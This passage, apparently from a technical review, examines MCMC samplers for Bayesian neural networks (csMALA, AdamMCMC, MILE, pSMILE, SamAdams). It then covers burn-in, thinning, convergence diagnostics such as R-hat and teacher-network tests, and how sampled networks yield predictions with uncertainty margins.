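It seems natural to keep the acceptance test and compute it on a batch as well. Bieringer and colleagues work out which distribution such a chain samples. In the algorithm they call stochastic MALA, every training example enters the batch independently with probability ρ, so the average batch size is nρ. Write Z_i = 1 if example i is in the batch and Z_i = 0 if it is not. The chain proposes new weights together with a new batch, and the test compares the loss of the new weights on the new batch with the loss of the old weights on the old batch. The batch loss is

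R_n(θ, Z) = (1/(nρ)) Σ Z_i ℓ_i(θ)

where ℓ_i(θ) is the loss on example i. Averaged over all possible batches, this equals the full training loss. But the test uses the exponential of the loss, and averaging an exponential gives a different result from taking the exponential of an average. The average of exp(−λR_n(θ, Z)) over batches is a product with one factor ρ exp(−λℓ_i/(nρ)) + 1 − ρ for each training example. The chain therefore samples a Gibbs posterior for another risk,

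R̄(θ) = −(1/λ) Σ log( ρ exp(−λℓ_i(θ)/(nρ)) + 1 − ρ )

which the paper calls the surrogate posterior. However badly a network does on an example, the example's factor cannot fall below 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.1, a single example can reduce the density by at most 10%. If the batches are very small and λ/(nρ) is very large, the surrogate approaches the prior, apart from spikes at weights that fit individual examples perfectly.

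The remedy, corrected stochastic MALA (csMALA), replaces the batch loss in the test with

(1/n) Σ Z_i ℓ_i(θ) + (log ρ / λ) Σ Z_i

The sum of the losses is now divided by n instead of nρ, and since log ρ is negative, each example in the batch earns a bonus. Averaging over batches as before gives the corrected risk

R̃(θ) = −(1/λ) Σ log( exp(−λℓ_i(θ)/n) + 1 − ρ )

The batch proportion ρ no longer appears in the exponential or in front of it. When λℓ_i/n is small, the logarithm is close to log(2 − ρ) − λℓ_i/(n(2 − ρ)), so R̃ is approximately a constant plus R_n/(2 − ρ). The corrected chain then behaves like a chain on the ordinary Gibbs posterior with λ divided by 2 − ρ, a number between 1 and 2. A user who wants a particular λ can start with a larger one to compensate.

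The table gives the factor by which one example multiplies the posterior density when ρ = 0.1, relative to an example the network fits perfectly.

| λℓ_i/n | Gibbs posterior | Batch test, uncorrected | Batch test, corrected | Gibbs posterior with λ/1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

The corrected version distinguishes bad fits from very bad ones over a wider range of losses, but it also has a floor of 0.47. Examples with a large loss still count for much less than they would in a real Gibbs posterior.

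For networks that predict a number with squared loss, Bieringer and colleagues bound the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each surrogate and the Gibbs posterior it approximates. The bound is proportional to λ²/(nρ) without the correction and to λ²/n with it. The correction also halves the constant, so for ρ = 0.1 the corrected bound is one-twentieth of the uncorrected one. If λ grows in proportion to n, however, both bounds grow too, and neither guarantees that the surrogate is close to its Gibbs posterior. The paper therefore also analyses the surrogates directly. Ignoring logarithms, the penalty for learning Q weights in the oracle inequality is of order Q/(nρ) for the uncorrected sampler and Q/n for csMALA. With 10,000 examples and ρ = 0.1, the uncorrected sampler has the guarantee of a method trained on only 1,000 examples.

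The full algorithm runs as follows:

1. Choose starting weights θ and draw a batch Z, including each example with probability ρ.
2. On this batch, compute the corrected loss R = (1/n) Σ Z_i ℓ_i(θ) + ζ (log ρ / λ) Σ Z_i and the gradient g = (1/(nρ)) Σ Z_i ∇ℓ_i(θ).
3. Draw a new batch Z' and a proposal θ' = θ − γg + sW. Compute R' and g' for θ' on the new batch.
4. Compute α = exp( λR − λR' + |θ' − θ + γg|²/(2s²) − |θ − θ' + γg'|²/(2s²) ).
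5. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is at most α, replace θ, R and g with θ', R' and g'. Otherwise keep all three.
6. Return to step 3. After an initial burn-in, save the weights at regular intervals.

The theory requires ζ = 1, but Bieringer and colleagues found it useful to tune ζ in practice. A likely reason is that with ζ = 1, every additional example in a batch multiplies the acceptance ratio by exp(−λℓ_i/n)/ρ, which is almost 10 if the network fits well and ρ = 0.1. Batches drawn from 10,000 examples then have an average size of 1,000, with a standard deviation of 30. Once the chain holds a batch of 1,030, a move to a batch of 1,000 has a ratio of around 10^−30, other things being equal, so the chain soon gets stuck on an unusually large batch. A smaller ζ can balance the increase from each added example against the typical loss. It also changes the target again. For well-fitted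 examples and ρ = 0.1, the effective λ then lies between λ/1.9 and λ/10. The paper leaves open whether the algorithm converges for general ζ, although the corrected sampler predicted better than the uncorrected one in its simulation.

### Adam updates as proposals

Most people train networks with a refinement of gradient descent such as Adam, and MALA's plain gradient steps are slow by comparison. Bieringer, Kasieczka and colleagues (2024), in *AdamMCMC*, put an Adam update inside the Metropolis-Hastings test. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, called momenta. One tracks the gradient g and the other its square:

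m₁ ← β₁ m₁ + (1 − β₁) g,  m₂ ← β₂ m₂ + (1 − β₂) g²

Adam then rescales both averages, because they started at zero, and subtracts u = γ m₁ / (√m₂ + δ) from the weights, where δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Weights with consistently large gradients get relatively smaller steps, and gradients that keep changing sign largely cancel out.

An optimiser's steps are long compared with the noise that a chain can add without ruining the loss, and this is the situation in which MALA can't retrace its moves. The solution in AdamMCMC is to add extra noise along the direction of the update. It draws the proposal from a normal distribution centred on θ − u with covariance

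σ² I + σ_u² u uᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, σ is the noise level in all directions and σ_u controls the additional noise along u, which stretches the proposals into a cigar-shaped cloud. For a median draw, the logarithm of the backward density is lower than that of the forward density by 2|u|²/(σ² + σ_u²|u|²). With σ_u = 0, this difference is again 18 for an update three times as long as σ. With σ_u = 10, it is at most 0.02 for updates of any length. The computation is fast because the covariance differs from a multiple of the identity in only one direction, so evaluating the density takes two vector products.

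The momenta depend on earlier weights, so the weights alone no longer form a Markov chain and must be analysed together with the momenta. According to the paper's first theorem, the combined chain leaves unchanged a joint distribution in which the weights follow the Gibbs posterior exactly. The theorem assumes that the momentum updates include a little random noise and that the acceptance ratio is multiplied by a correction factor, which compares how well the momenta match the gradients at the old and new weights.

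The second theorem is about getting there. If the loss and its gradient are bounded, the distance between the distribution of the weights after k steps and the Gibbs posterior is at most a constant times

(1 − a)^k + bβ

where β is the larger of β₁ and β₂, a lies between 0 and 1, and b is positive. The distance here is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The first term vanishes as the chain runs, although a shrinks exponentially with the number of weights. The second term does not vanish, and it is small only if β is small. In their main experiments, Bieringer and colleagues set β₁ and β₂ to 0.99. For momenta that strong, the theorem gives little assurance that the chain approaches the posterior at all.

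The program also departs from the theory by adding no noise to the momenta and setting the correction factor to 1, on the grounds that, after burn-in, the gradients are small and close to their running averages. But the exact factor divides the mismatch between momenta and gradients by the variance of the momentum noise, so the smaller the assumed noise, the more closely the two must agree for this approximation to hold. The program then computes the acceptance test on batches without the log ρ correction, which biases the result as in stochastic MALA.

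The paper measures the effect of this last shortcut by comparing a test on batches of 512 with a test on the full data. The losses along the chains looked much the same, and the full test accepted slightly fewer proposals. This is reassuring only about short runs, because the team could manage only short runs with the full test. Less reassuringly, the disagreement between sampled networks rose with σ but hardly changed when λ varied over seven orders of magnitude. If a chain had reached its Gibbs posterior, the disagreement should depend on λ, which is part of the posterior, and hardly at all on σ, which is only a setting of the sampler.

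### Samplers from 2025 and 2026

Several newer samplers drop the acceptance test and try to keep the bias small by controlling the step size. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) explain in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* that the acceptance rate falls exponentially with the squared energy error of a move. This error grows with the number of weights, so a sampler with a test must take shorter steps for larger networks. They add that without a test, a modest reduction in the step size can make the bias negligible compared with the errors from a poor starting point and a finite number of samples.

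The best step size depends on how steep the loss surface is around the chain's current position. A long step can cause large errors in the chain's path where the surface is steep, while short steps waste computation where it is flat. *A Langevin Sampling Algorithm Inspired by the Adam Optimizer*, by Leimkuhler, Lohmann and Whalley (2025), presents SamAdams, a method that adapts the step size as the chain moves. SamAdams uses the same dynamics with momentum and friction as SGHMC, but takes shorter steps when a running average of the gradient's size is high, down to a fixed minimum. It uses one step size for the whole network, whereas Adam scales the step of each weight separately.

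Varying the step size distorts the sample, because a chain that slows down on steep ground records more states there. SamAdams corrects for this by weighting each state in proportion to its step size. If the chain takes steps of 0.01 in a steep valley and 0.1 on a plateau, a state from the valley gets a tenth of the weight of one from the plateau. The adjustment adds almost no computation, since the chain needs the gradient anyway. Leimkuhler and colleagues prove that, over a fixed stretch of time, halving the basic step cuts the error in these weighted averages to about a quarter. They leave the long-run bias to future work.

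Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles (MILE) change the motion itself. The chain moves through the space of weights at constant speed, and only its direction u, a vector of length 1, can change:

dθ = u dt
du = (I − u uᵀ) ( ∇log π_λ(θ) / (d − 1) dt + η dW )

Here d is the number of weights, W is now a continuous random motion and η sets the strength of the noise. The matrix I − u uᵀ removes the part of any vector that points along u, so the gradient and the noise can change the chain's direction but not its speed. The gradient steers the chain towards weights with a higher posterior density. The noise adds no energy, so the method needs no friction to remove any. In continuous time the posterior is a stationary distribution for any η, even zero, but some noise helps the chain reach unexplored regions.

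MILE starts each chain from a separately trained network, so the chain doesn't need a long search for weights with a low loss. During the first 40,000 steps, which are burn-in, the sampler adjusts the step size. Exact motion would conserve energy, so the sampler measures the energy fluctuations and adjusts the step size to bring them to a target that becomes stricter over time. It tunes η over the next 10,000 steps and draws samples during the last 10,000, of which the user keeps every 10th or every 100th. Each step requires two gradients, so a chain always requires 120,000.

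The main competitor was the No-U-Turn Sampler, a form of HMC that sets the length of each trajectory automatically. In the scaling tests, it almost always used near its limit of 1,024 gradients per sample, or about 1.1 million per chain. On a protein dataset, it took 153 minutes to sample small networks, while MILE took 20 minutes and made slightly better predictions. MILE had no speed advantage on the smallest dataset. MILE still uses all the training data for every gradient, and Sommer and colleagues name large datasets as a remaining limitation.

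Sommer and colleagues (2026) replace the full gradients with batch gradients. Noise does not harm the microcanonical motion, so they hoped that batch noise could replace the deliberate noise. They prove that this works in continuous time if the batch noise is equally strong in all directions. Real batch noise is much stronger for some weights than for others, which makes the chain sample the wrong distribution. On a stretched bell curve in ten dimensions, the simplest batch version had a bias score of 0.003 with even noise and 0.245 with uneven noise, which was worse than SGLD's 0.184. To even out the noise, they estimate it for each weight's gradient from a running average and rescale the weights, which lowered the score to 0.038.

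On a larger network, an image classifier with 428,000 weights, the batch versions with preset step sizes drifted into regions of high loss, with or without rescaling. The final method, pSMILE, measures the energy error of every step. It shortens the next step by 2% if the error is unusually large and lengthens it by 2% if unusually small. If the error exceeds the estimated 98th percentile of recent errors, the chain returns to its previous weights and loses its momentum. pSMILE ran on a network with 22 million weights.

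The chain goes back when an error exceeds a fixed threshold. Unlike a Metropolis-Hastings rejection, this rule does not compare forward and backward moves, so it does not establish detailed balance. It keeps the chain from diverging but does not remove the bias. Sommer and colleagues acknowledge that some bias also remains because they rescale each weight separately and ignore correlations in the noise. They consider an exact correction generally infeasible for samplers that use batch gradients.

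## How are burn-in, thinning and the number of chains chosen?

A Markov chain reaches the right distribution only in the long run, so the user of a finite run must decide how many early states to discard, how many of the remaining ones to save, and whether to run one chain or several. In their work on MILE, Sommer and colleagues divide the error of the final average into three parts. Initialisation error comes from the starting point, Monte Carlo error comes from the limited number of samples, and discretisation error is the bias of samplers that skip the acceptance test. Burn-in reduces initialisation error, and longer or additional chains reduce Monte Carlo error, but neither removes discretisation error.

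### Discarding the early states

Suppose a quantity, such as the network's output for one input, moves on average 1% of the remaining way towards its long-run mean at each step. If it starts 10 standard deviations from that mean, the expected distance falls to 0.1 standard deviations after about 460 steps, so a burn-in of 500 steps is enough. In a run of 100,000 steps, keeping the early states would shift the average by only 0.01 standard deviations, so burn-in hardly matters. It matters when the run is short compared with the time it takes for the starting point to stop affecting the chain's states, as is usual with neural networks.

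The time a chain needs to reach its long-run distribution isn't known in advance. Bieringer and colleagues suggest plotting the training loss against the number of steps and ending the burn-in where the loss stabilises. This takes little effort because the sampler computes a loss anyway. While the loss is still falling, the chain has not reached its long-run distribution, and it may not have done so even after the loss levels off.

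Different functions of the weights settle at different speeds, so the training loss can level off before some predictions do. The loss depends only on the outputs for the training inputs, which in the csMALA simulation lie between −0.8 and −0.2 and between 0.2 and 0.8. Because the loss doesn't include the network's outputs in the gap between these ranges, they could still be drifting long after it levels off. Yet the gap is where the user most needs to know the uncertainty. It seems safer to plot some predictions as well, including predictions for unfamiliar inputs.

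A chain can also get trapped in one region of low training loss. If the loss between two such regions is 0.01 higher than inside them and λ = 10,000, the posterior density between them is e^100 times lower, ignoring the effect of the prior. A chain that moves in small steps will almost never cross, and its loss will look flat even if the other region holds most of the posterior probability.

### Starting from a trained network

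Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran many chains from random starting weights, and a lot of them got stuck almost immediately, especially in ReLU networks. They attribute this to the starting weights, because a ReLU unit that outputs zero for every training input gives the sampler no gradient for changing its incoming weights. Larger networks were also less reliable, even with tanh units, which do not have this problem.

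Their remedy, which MILE later adopted, is to start each chain from a separately trained network. A warm-up of 100 steps then gave competitive predictions, whereas the best chains from random starts had needed 10,000. The csMALA simulation also started from a network trained for 2,000 steps with stochastic gradient descent.

A trained network is still not a typical draw from the posterior. For a bell-shaped posterior over d weights with a flat prior, the training loss of a draw is on average d/(2λ) above the minimum, because there are far more settings a short distance from the minimum than right next to it. With 1,000 weights and λ = 100,000, the difference is 0.005. Sommer and colleagues attribute MILE's need for a long warm-up, despite its trained starting weights, to this mismatch. When a chain starts from trained weights, its loss should rise before it levels off. If the chain takes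 very small steps, its loss may look flat from the beginning, and the plot is then almost useless for judging burn-in.

Some samplers, such as MILE, tune their settings during burn-in. Those settings should stay fixed afterwards, because adjusting them based on the chain's past can change the distribution it samples. The csMALA simulation, however, retuned the correction factor ζ every 100 steps and restarted the algorithm from the current weights after 100 rejected proposals in a row. These measures probably helped the chains to move, but the theory doesn't cover them.

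### What a correlated sample is worth

Neighbouring states of a chain resemble each other, so 100,000 states contain much less information than 100,000 independent draws. The autocorrelation at lag k, written r_k, is the correlation between a quantity at one step and the same quantity k steps later. For a long chain of N states, the effective sample size is

N_eff = N / (1 + 2(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …))

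This is the number of independent draws that would give an equally precise average. If the correlation shrinks by the same factor at each lag, with r_k = 0.99^k, the sum in the inner brackets is 99 and the denominator is 199. A run of 100,000 steps is then equivalent to about 500 independent draws.

Thinning means saving only every c-th state. The table shows what it does to the 100,000 steps in this example.

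| Gap c | Networks saved | Correlation between neighbours | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.99 | 503 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 0.82 | 501 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.37 | 464 |
| 200 | 500 | 0.13 | 382 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.00 | 100 |

Thinning with a gap of 20 loses almost no information, because the discarded states are nearly identical to the saved ones. A gap of 200 loses about a quarter of the information, and a gap of 1,000 loses four-fifths. The networks saved with the longest gap are practically independent, but this is a poor reason to choose it, because also saving the states in between would give the user more information.

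Each quantity computed from a chain has its own effective sample size. The training loss may fluctuate quickly while the output for an unfamiliar input changes slowly, in which case the effective sample size is large for the loss and small for the output. For the No-U-Turn Sampler, Sommer and colleagues cite typical values of around 10% of the number of samples. A chain trapped in one region may have an estimated effective sample size in the thousands, but the estimate does not account for regions the chain has never visited.

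### When thinning pays

Thinning discards information, but many users of MCMC do it by habit to make the samples look independent. William Link and Mitchell Eaton argued against this habit in *On thinning of chains in MCMC* (2012). An average over all the states after burn-in is more precise than one over a thinned set, and correlation between the states does not prevent computing it. In their view, thinning makes sense mainly when storage or later processing is limited.

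For neural networks, saved states usually take a lot of space to store and a lot of computation to use. The particle-physics classifier in the AdamMCMC experiments has 366,160 weights, or about 1.5 megabytes at four bytes each. Saving 100,000 states would take 146 gigabytes, while saving 500 would take 0.7 gigabytes. For a network with 22 million weights, 100,000 states would take almost nine terabytes. Every new input must also pass through every saved network, so predicting with 500 networks takes 500 times as much computation as predicting with one.

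The statistician Art Owen worked out in 2017 when thinning improves precision for a fixed amount of computing time. Suppose that advancing the chain by one step takes one unit of time and evaluating a saved state takes t units. If the autocorrelation shrinks by a factor r at each step, the time needed to reach a given precision is proportional to

(c + t) · (1 + r^c) / (1 − r^c)

The first factor is the time spent per saved state, and the rest accounts for the correlation between saved states. For positive r, some thinning saves time when t exceeds (1 − r)²/(2r). With r = 0.99, this threshold is about 0.00005, so thinning helps unless evaluating a state takes almost no time. If evaluation takes as long as one step, the best gap is about 39 steps, which nearly halves the total time.

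A step of AdamMCMC uses 512 examples, while the test set contains 400,000, so running one saved network on the whole test set might take as long as 200 steps. For t = 200 and r = 0.99, the best gap is about 215, and thinning cuts the total time by a factor of 76. Link and Eaton compare averages from a chain that has already run, whereas Owen lets the user use the saved evaluation time to run a longer chain, so their results are compatible.

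### What ten or twenty networks can show

The settings in the published experiments differ widely.

| Sampler | Steps per chain | Burn-in | Gap | Networks saved per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamMCMC | 240,000 | 115,200 | 12,000 | 10 |
| csMALA, ρ = 0.3 | about 433,000 | about 333,000 | 5,000 | 20 |
| csMALA, ρ = 0.1 | 150,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 20 |
| MILE | 60,000 | 50,000 | 10 or 100 | 1,000 or 100 |

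For AdamMCMC, Bieringer and colleagues ran 100 epochs of 2,400 steps each, discarded the first 48 epochs and kept the network from every fifth epoch after that. In the csMALA simulation, the burn-in was supposed to be 100,000 steps divided by the batch proportion ρ. For ρ = 0.1 this would have been a million steps, but Bieringer and colleagues cut it to 50,000 to limit the computation, so the chains with the noisiest acceptance test had the shortest burn-in.

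Ten or twenty networks are enough for a useful mean prediction if they are close to independent. If the outputs for one input follow a bell curve, the average of ten has an error of about 0.32 posterior standard deviations, and the average of twenty has an error of 0.22. The standard deviation is harder to estimate, with a relative error of about 24% from ten networks and 16% from twenty. AdamMCMC measures spread by the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles of ten outputs, which has a relative error of more than a third. These errors don't average out completely over a large test set, because the same ten networks make all the predictions.

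Small samples can also miss disagreement altogether. If 10% of the posterior's networks would label an input differently from the rest, ten independent draws have a 35% chance of including none of them, and twenty draws have a 12% chance. Using rare disagreement as a warning sign therefore requires more networks than estimating an average.

Twenty draws are too few to estimate an extreme quantile reliably. The csMALA simulation used twenty to estimate a radius around the mean prediction that should contain 99.5% of the posterior, so the estimate is close to the largest of the twenty distances from the mean. On average, the largest of twenty independent draws exceeds only about 95% of the distribution, and it would take 199 draws to raise this to 99.5%.

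### Comparing chains with each other

If several chains start in different places and all reach the posterior, their samples should be indistinguishable. The usual check is a statistic called R-hat. For M chains of N states each, compute the average variance within a chain, W, and the variance of the M chain averages, B. Then

R̂ = √( ( (1 − 1/N) W + B ) / W )

When the chains agree, B is small and R-hat is close to 1, but both are large when the chains have settled around different values. People commonly accept R-hat values below 1.1, or below 1.01 if they are strict. Modern versions also split each chain in half and compare the halves as separate chains, so that a chain that is still drifting raises R-hat.

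R-hat works badly on the weights of a neural network, because swapping two hidden units along with their outgoing weights, or rescaling a ReLU unit, changes the weights but not the function. Suppose one hidden unit has an incoming weight near 1 and another has one near 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 within a chain. If one chain settles in this arrangement and another settles in the swapped one, the incoming weight of the unit in the first position has an R-hat of about 14, although the two chains may make identical predictions. The csMALA network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, has about 10^316 equivalent arrangements of its hidden units.

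R-hat can also make the weights look closer to convergence than they are. *Connecting the Dots* reports that weights in deeper layers vary much more within each chain. Since the within-chain variance W is in the denominator of R-hat, this variation lowers R-hat, and averaging it over all the weights may make the whole network appear converged when its first layer is not.

Rearranging the hidden units doesn't change a network's predictions, so computing R-hat on predictions avoids the symmetry problem. In their large 2021 study of HMC, Izmailov and colleagues computed it separately for the output on each test input. Sommer and colleagues object that even this check penalises useful differences between chains. In their experiments, chains in a well-calibrated collection still differed substantially in their predictions because they had explored different regions of parameter space.

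One proposal is to check each chain on its own by cutting it into four equal pieces and treating them as separate chains in the formula for R-hat. Values near or below 1.1 coincided with good predictions and calibration. The proposal also includes plotting how well each chain predicts held-out data as its samples accumulate, and stopping chains that have settled or gone wrong.

A chain that passes this test has settled somewhere, but it may not have sampled the posterior. If the chains disagree in their predictions, no single chain represents the posterior, and the result of running only one depends on its starting point. The disagreement may improve the pooled prediction, but it is a sign that the sampler cannot move between regions in the time available.

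### A test with a known answer

All of these checks lack a real draw from the posterior to compare with. Piccioli, Troiani and Zdeborová (2023), in *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks*, found a way to produce one, as long as the user is willing to work with made-up labels:

1. Draw the weights of a "teacher" network from the prior.
2. Use the teacher to label the training inputs, adding noise as the model prescribes.
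3. Start one chain at the teacher's weights and another wherever the user would normally start.
4. Follow a quantity such as the test error in both chains, and note when the two curves merge.

The method works because drawing the weights from the prior and then the labels given the weights produces the same joint distribution as drawing the labels first and then the weights from the posterior. Given the labels, the teacher's weights are therefore an exact draw from the posterior, and the chain that starts there needs no burn-in. The merging time is a lower limit on the other chain's burn-in, since some other quantity may take longer to settle.

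Piccioli and colleagues tried the test on a network with 10 hidden units and 521 weights. They used Gibbs sampling, and made it practical by adding a little noise to the input and output of every hidden unit. For a chain that started with all weights at zero, the common checks gave very different estimates of the burn-in. One checks whether the gradient of the log posterior averages zero, as it should under the posterior, and it was satisfied after only 20 steps. R-hat on the outputs suggested about 60,000 steps, and the teacher's chain suggested about 100,000.

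Two chains with random starts both got stuck at a test error of around 0.001, well above that of the chain that started from the teacher. Because they were stuck at the same level, R-hat fell close to 1 and stayed there, and their test error was also flat. Burn-in would have looked finished by both of the usual checks, but the chains never reached the posterior.

The team then ran several samplers on 72 artificial datasets for up to five and a half hours each. With less noise in the model (a higher λ), fewer runs reached the posterior for every sampler. HMC was the fastest when it succeeded, taking 130 seconds on average compared with 2,700 for MALA, but it succeeded about 20% less often than Gibbs sampling. Samplers can fail to converge with only 521 weights, so it would be rash to assume that they have converged with 366,160.

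The test can't be used with real labels, because nobody knows a posterior draw for them. For MNIST, Piccioli and colleagues had to go back to waiting for the error to level off. The test may still be useful as a trial run, in which a user keeps the real inputs and architecture, replaces the labels with a teacher's, and sees how long the chain takes to pass. If the chain fails, there is little reason to trust it on the real labels. Passing is weaker evidence, because real labels may produce a posterior with a different shape.

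### Many short chains or one long one

If a chain could move freely through the posterior, one long run would use computation more efficiently than several short ones, because every chain needs its own burn-in. Ten MILE chains of 60,000 steps each keep 100,000 steps in total after burn-in, while a single chain of 600,000 steps would keep 550,000. But ten chains can run in parallel on ten processors and finish in a tenth of the time. And if the single chain is trapped in one region, its extra 450,000 steps only sample that region more densely.

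Experiments with neural networks mostly favour several chains. Sommer and colleagues varied the numbers of chains and of samples per chain in small networks for tabular data. With few chains or few samples, the predictive intervals contained too few of the test outcomes, but the proportion approached its nominal value as either number grew. Additional chains improved the likelihood of the test data more than they improved the squared error, which suggests that they help more with the uncertainty than with the mean prediction.

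These results came from at most twelve chains, although even a small network has more than 10^200 equivalent arrangements of its weights. Most of these don't need to be visited, because a second copy of the same function adds nothing to a prediction. *Connecting the Dots* also contains evidence that the regions are less separate than they seem. In a seven-layer network, the first-layer weights of ten chains stayed in distinct regions, but the weights in deeper layers spread out and overlapped. The paper suggests that a set of chains may only need to cover the few distinct regions in the early layers. It also cites work by Wiese and colleagues, who ran more than 1,200 chains and found that the benefit levelled off early.

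In the MILE experiments, the accuracy gained by combining chains varied with the network and the dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, single chains averaged 76.7% accuracy for a network with 7,452 weights, and all the chains combined reached 88.5%. For a network with 61,706 weights, combining the chains raised accuracy from 91.9% to 92.5%. On a small dataset of radar signals, accuracy was 95.8% with or without combining them.

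The collection of short chains used several times as much computation as the single long chain, so these figures do not settle which approach is better. Some indirect evidence suggests that longer chains would not have closed the gap. When Sommer and colleagues started from trained networks, increasing the number of samples from 1,000 to as many as 10,000 improved results only marginally. In the MILE experiments, a much longer warm-up helped only slightly. By 2026, Sommer and colleagues were treating the use of several chains from different starting points as an established way to deal with separate regions, although much of the evidence comes from overlapping groups of authors.

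Using several chains also makes it more likely that one goes wrong. On a concrete-strength dataset, the pooled predictions from 100 samples had an average error of 0.70 (standard deviation 0.71 over three splits of the data), compared with 0.31 for 1,000 samples. A few bad samples in one split could explain this. In an earlier comparison with random starts, the same team pooled only the chains that had predicted better than a linear model. This is sensible if the goal is good predictions, but the resulting collection is no longer a sample from the posterior.

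Even without such a selection, pooling trapped chains does not recover the posterior. Suppose one region holds 90% of the posterior's probability and another holds 10%, and half the chains start in each region and never leave. The pooled sample then gives each region a weight of 50%. These weights depend on where training ended, and running the same chains ten times as long would not noticeably change them.

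## How do the sampled networks give a prediction and a margin of error?

After burn-in and thinning, the user has N saved settings of the weights, θ_1 to θ_N, and averages the outputs of these networks for an input x:

f̄(x) = (1/N) Σ f_{θ_k}(x)

The average of the N sampled networks' outputs at x approximates the posterior mean prediction, ∫ f_θ(x) π_λ(θ) dθ. For a classifier, the outputs are softmax probabilities, and the user averages them separately for each label. The margin of error comes from the spread of the N outputs around their average.

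### Why the average beats a typical draw

Take one input with the true value y, and write f_k for the output of network k. Then

(1/N) Σ (f_k − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + (1/N) Σ (f_k − f̄)²

The cross term drops out because deviations from an average sum to zero. The squared error of the average prediction is therefore at most the average squared error of the networks, and the same holds for the excess risk in the oracle inequality. Suppose three networks predict 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and the true value is 0.4. Their squared errors average 0.097, while their mean prediction of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.01. The difference, 0.087, is the variance of the three predictions, which measures their disagreement. The second network was exactly right, so the average can be less accurate than the best network, but we don't know in advance which network is best.

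By Jensen's inequality, the loss of the averaged prediction is at most the average loss of the individual networks whenever the loss is convex, meaning that its graph between any two points never rises above the straight line joining them. Bieringer and colleagues use this to extend their oracle inequality from a single random draw to the posterior mean. The negative log-likelihood is convex in the predicted probability. If two networks give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average loss is 1.20, while the loss for the averaged probability of 0.5 is 0.69.

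The error rate is not convex, so averaging the networks' probabilities can increase it. Suppose three networks choose between two labels and give the correct one probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10. Two of them are right, but the average is 0.37, so the combined prediction is wrong.

Averaging the weights instead of the predictions would take less computation, since only one network would have to be run, but the averaged network can fail to compute the function that the sampled networks compute. For example, a network with two ReLU units and no biases computes f(x) = x if one unit has incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and the other has incoming and outgoing weights of −1. Swapping the two units changes the weights but not the function. Averaging the weights before and after the swap makes them all zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input, whereas averaging the two networks'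 predictions still gives x.

In a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, predicting with the averaged weights gives the same result as averaging the predictions. In a neural network, the two results may be close if all the samples come from one small region of weight space, but they may not be if the samples come from separate chains.

### A margin for a number

For a network that predicts a number, the natural measure of disagreement is the variance across networks:

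V(x) = (1/(N − 1)) Σ (f_k(x) − f̄(x))²

The square root of the variance V is a margin of error for the underlying function at x. The Monte Carlo error of the average is a different quantity, equal to √(V/N) when the networks are independent. Saving more networks shrinks the Monte Carlo error towards zero but leaves V roughly unchanged, because V reflects how well the training data determined the function.

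A new measurement also contains noise. If the noise has variance σ² and is independent of the training data, the variance to expect around the mean prediction is

V(x) + σ²

where V is the epistemic part and σ² the aleatoric part. Suppose that the networks average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If both follow bell curves, the 95% margin is 3.0 ± 0.4 for the function and 3.0 ± 1.1 for the next measurement. More training data could narrow the first margin a lot but the second only slightly. The user can estimate σ² from the errors on held-out examples, although these also include the error of the mean prediction and so give a slightly high figure.

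Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, study a case in which both parts have exact formulas. They allow only a finite list of settings for the inner layers, and give the p weights of the last layer a bell-curve prior. For each setting on the list, the prediction for a new measurement is a bell curve with variance

γ² + (γ²/p) x̃ᵀ ( X Xᵀ/p + γ² I )⁻¹ x̃

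Here γ² is the noise variance, x̃ holds the outputs of the last hidden layer for the new input, and the columns of X hold the corresponding outputs for the training inputs. The second term is large when the new input activates the hidden units in a combination that was rare in training. The full prediction is a weighted mixture of these bell curves, one for each setting on the list.

The bell curves can have different centres, so the mixture can have several peaks. In one experiment, Fisher and Marzouk drew 200,000 random settings for the inner layer of a two-layer network. With 10 inputs, up to 98% of the settings received a non-negligible weight in the mixture. With more inputs, and about as many training examples as last-layer weights, often only one setting did. They then constructed 1,000 settings to have the same training error, and found predictions with several peaks here too.

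A mean and a standard deviation describe a prediction badly when the networks' outputs cluster around separate values. If half the networks predict a value near 0 and half near 1, the mean is about 0.5, which none of them predicts. A histogram of the N outputs would show the two peaks. Fisher and Marzouk caution that a continuous prior might fill in the space between the peaks, but even then a method that explores only one peak would understate the uncertainty.

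In the same study, the spread of the predictions did not shrink when the training set, the number of inputs and the network all grew in proportion. So V need not fall as data accumulate if the user also enlarges the network.

The margin of error can be based on quantiles instead of the variance. AdamMCMC uses the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles, which is about 1.35 standard deviations for a bell curve. Stray values affect this distance less than they affect the standard deviation. If 19 networks predict 1 and one predicts 5, the standard deviation is 0.9 and the distance between the quantiles is zero. Ignoring the stray value helps if it comes from a chain that went wrong, but it hides a real alternative if no other network in the sample represents it.

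### Splitting a classifier's uncertainty

For a classifier, people usually measure uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities,

H(p) = −Σ_j p_j log p_j

which is zero if one label has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, log K, if K labels are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the maximum for two labels is 0.69 nats.

Write p^(k) for the probabilities from network k and p̄ for their average. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

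H(p̄) = (1/N) Σ H(p^(k)) + (1/N) Σ KL(p^(k)‖p̄)

The first sum, the expected entropy, measures how undecided the individual networks are, and people use it to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. The second sum, the mutual information, measures how far the networks' predictions are from their average, and people use it to estimate epistemic uncertainty. It is also how much a user would expect to learn about which network is right by seeing the true label. In practice, one computes the mutual information by subtracting the expected entropy from the entropy of the average prediction.

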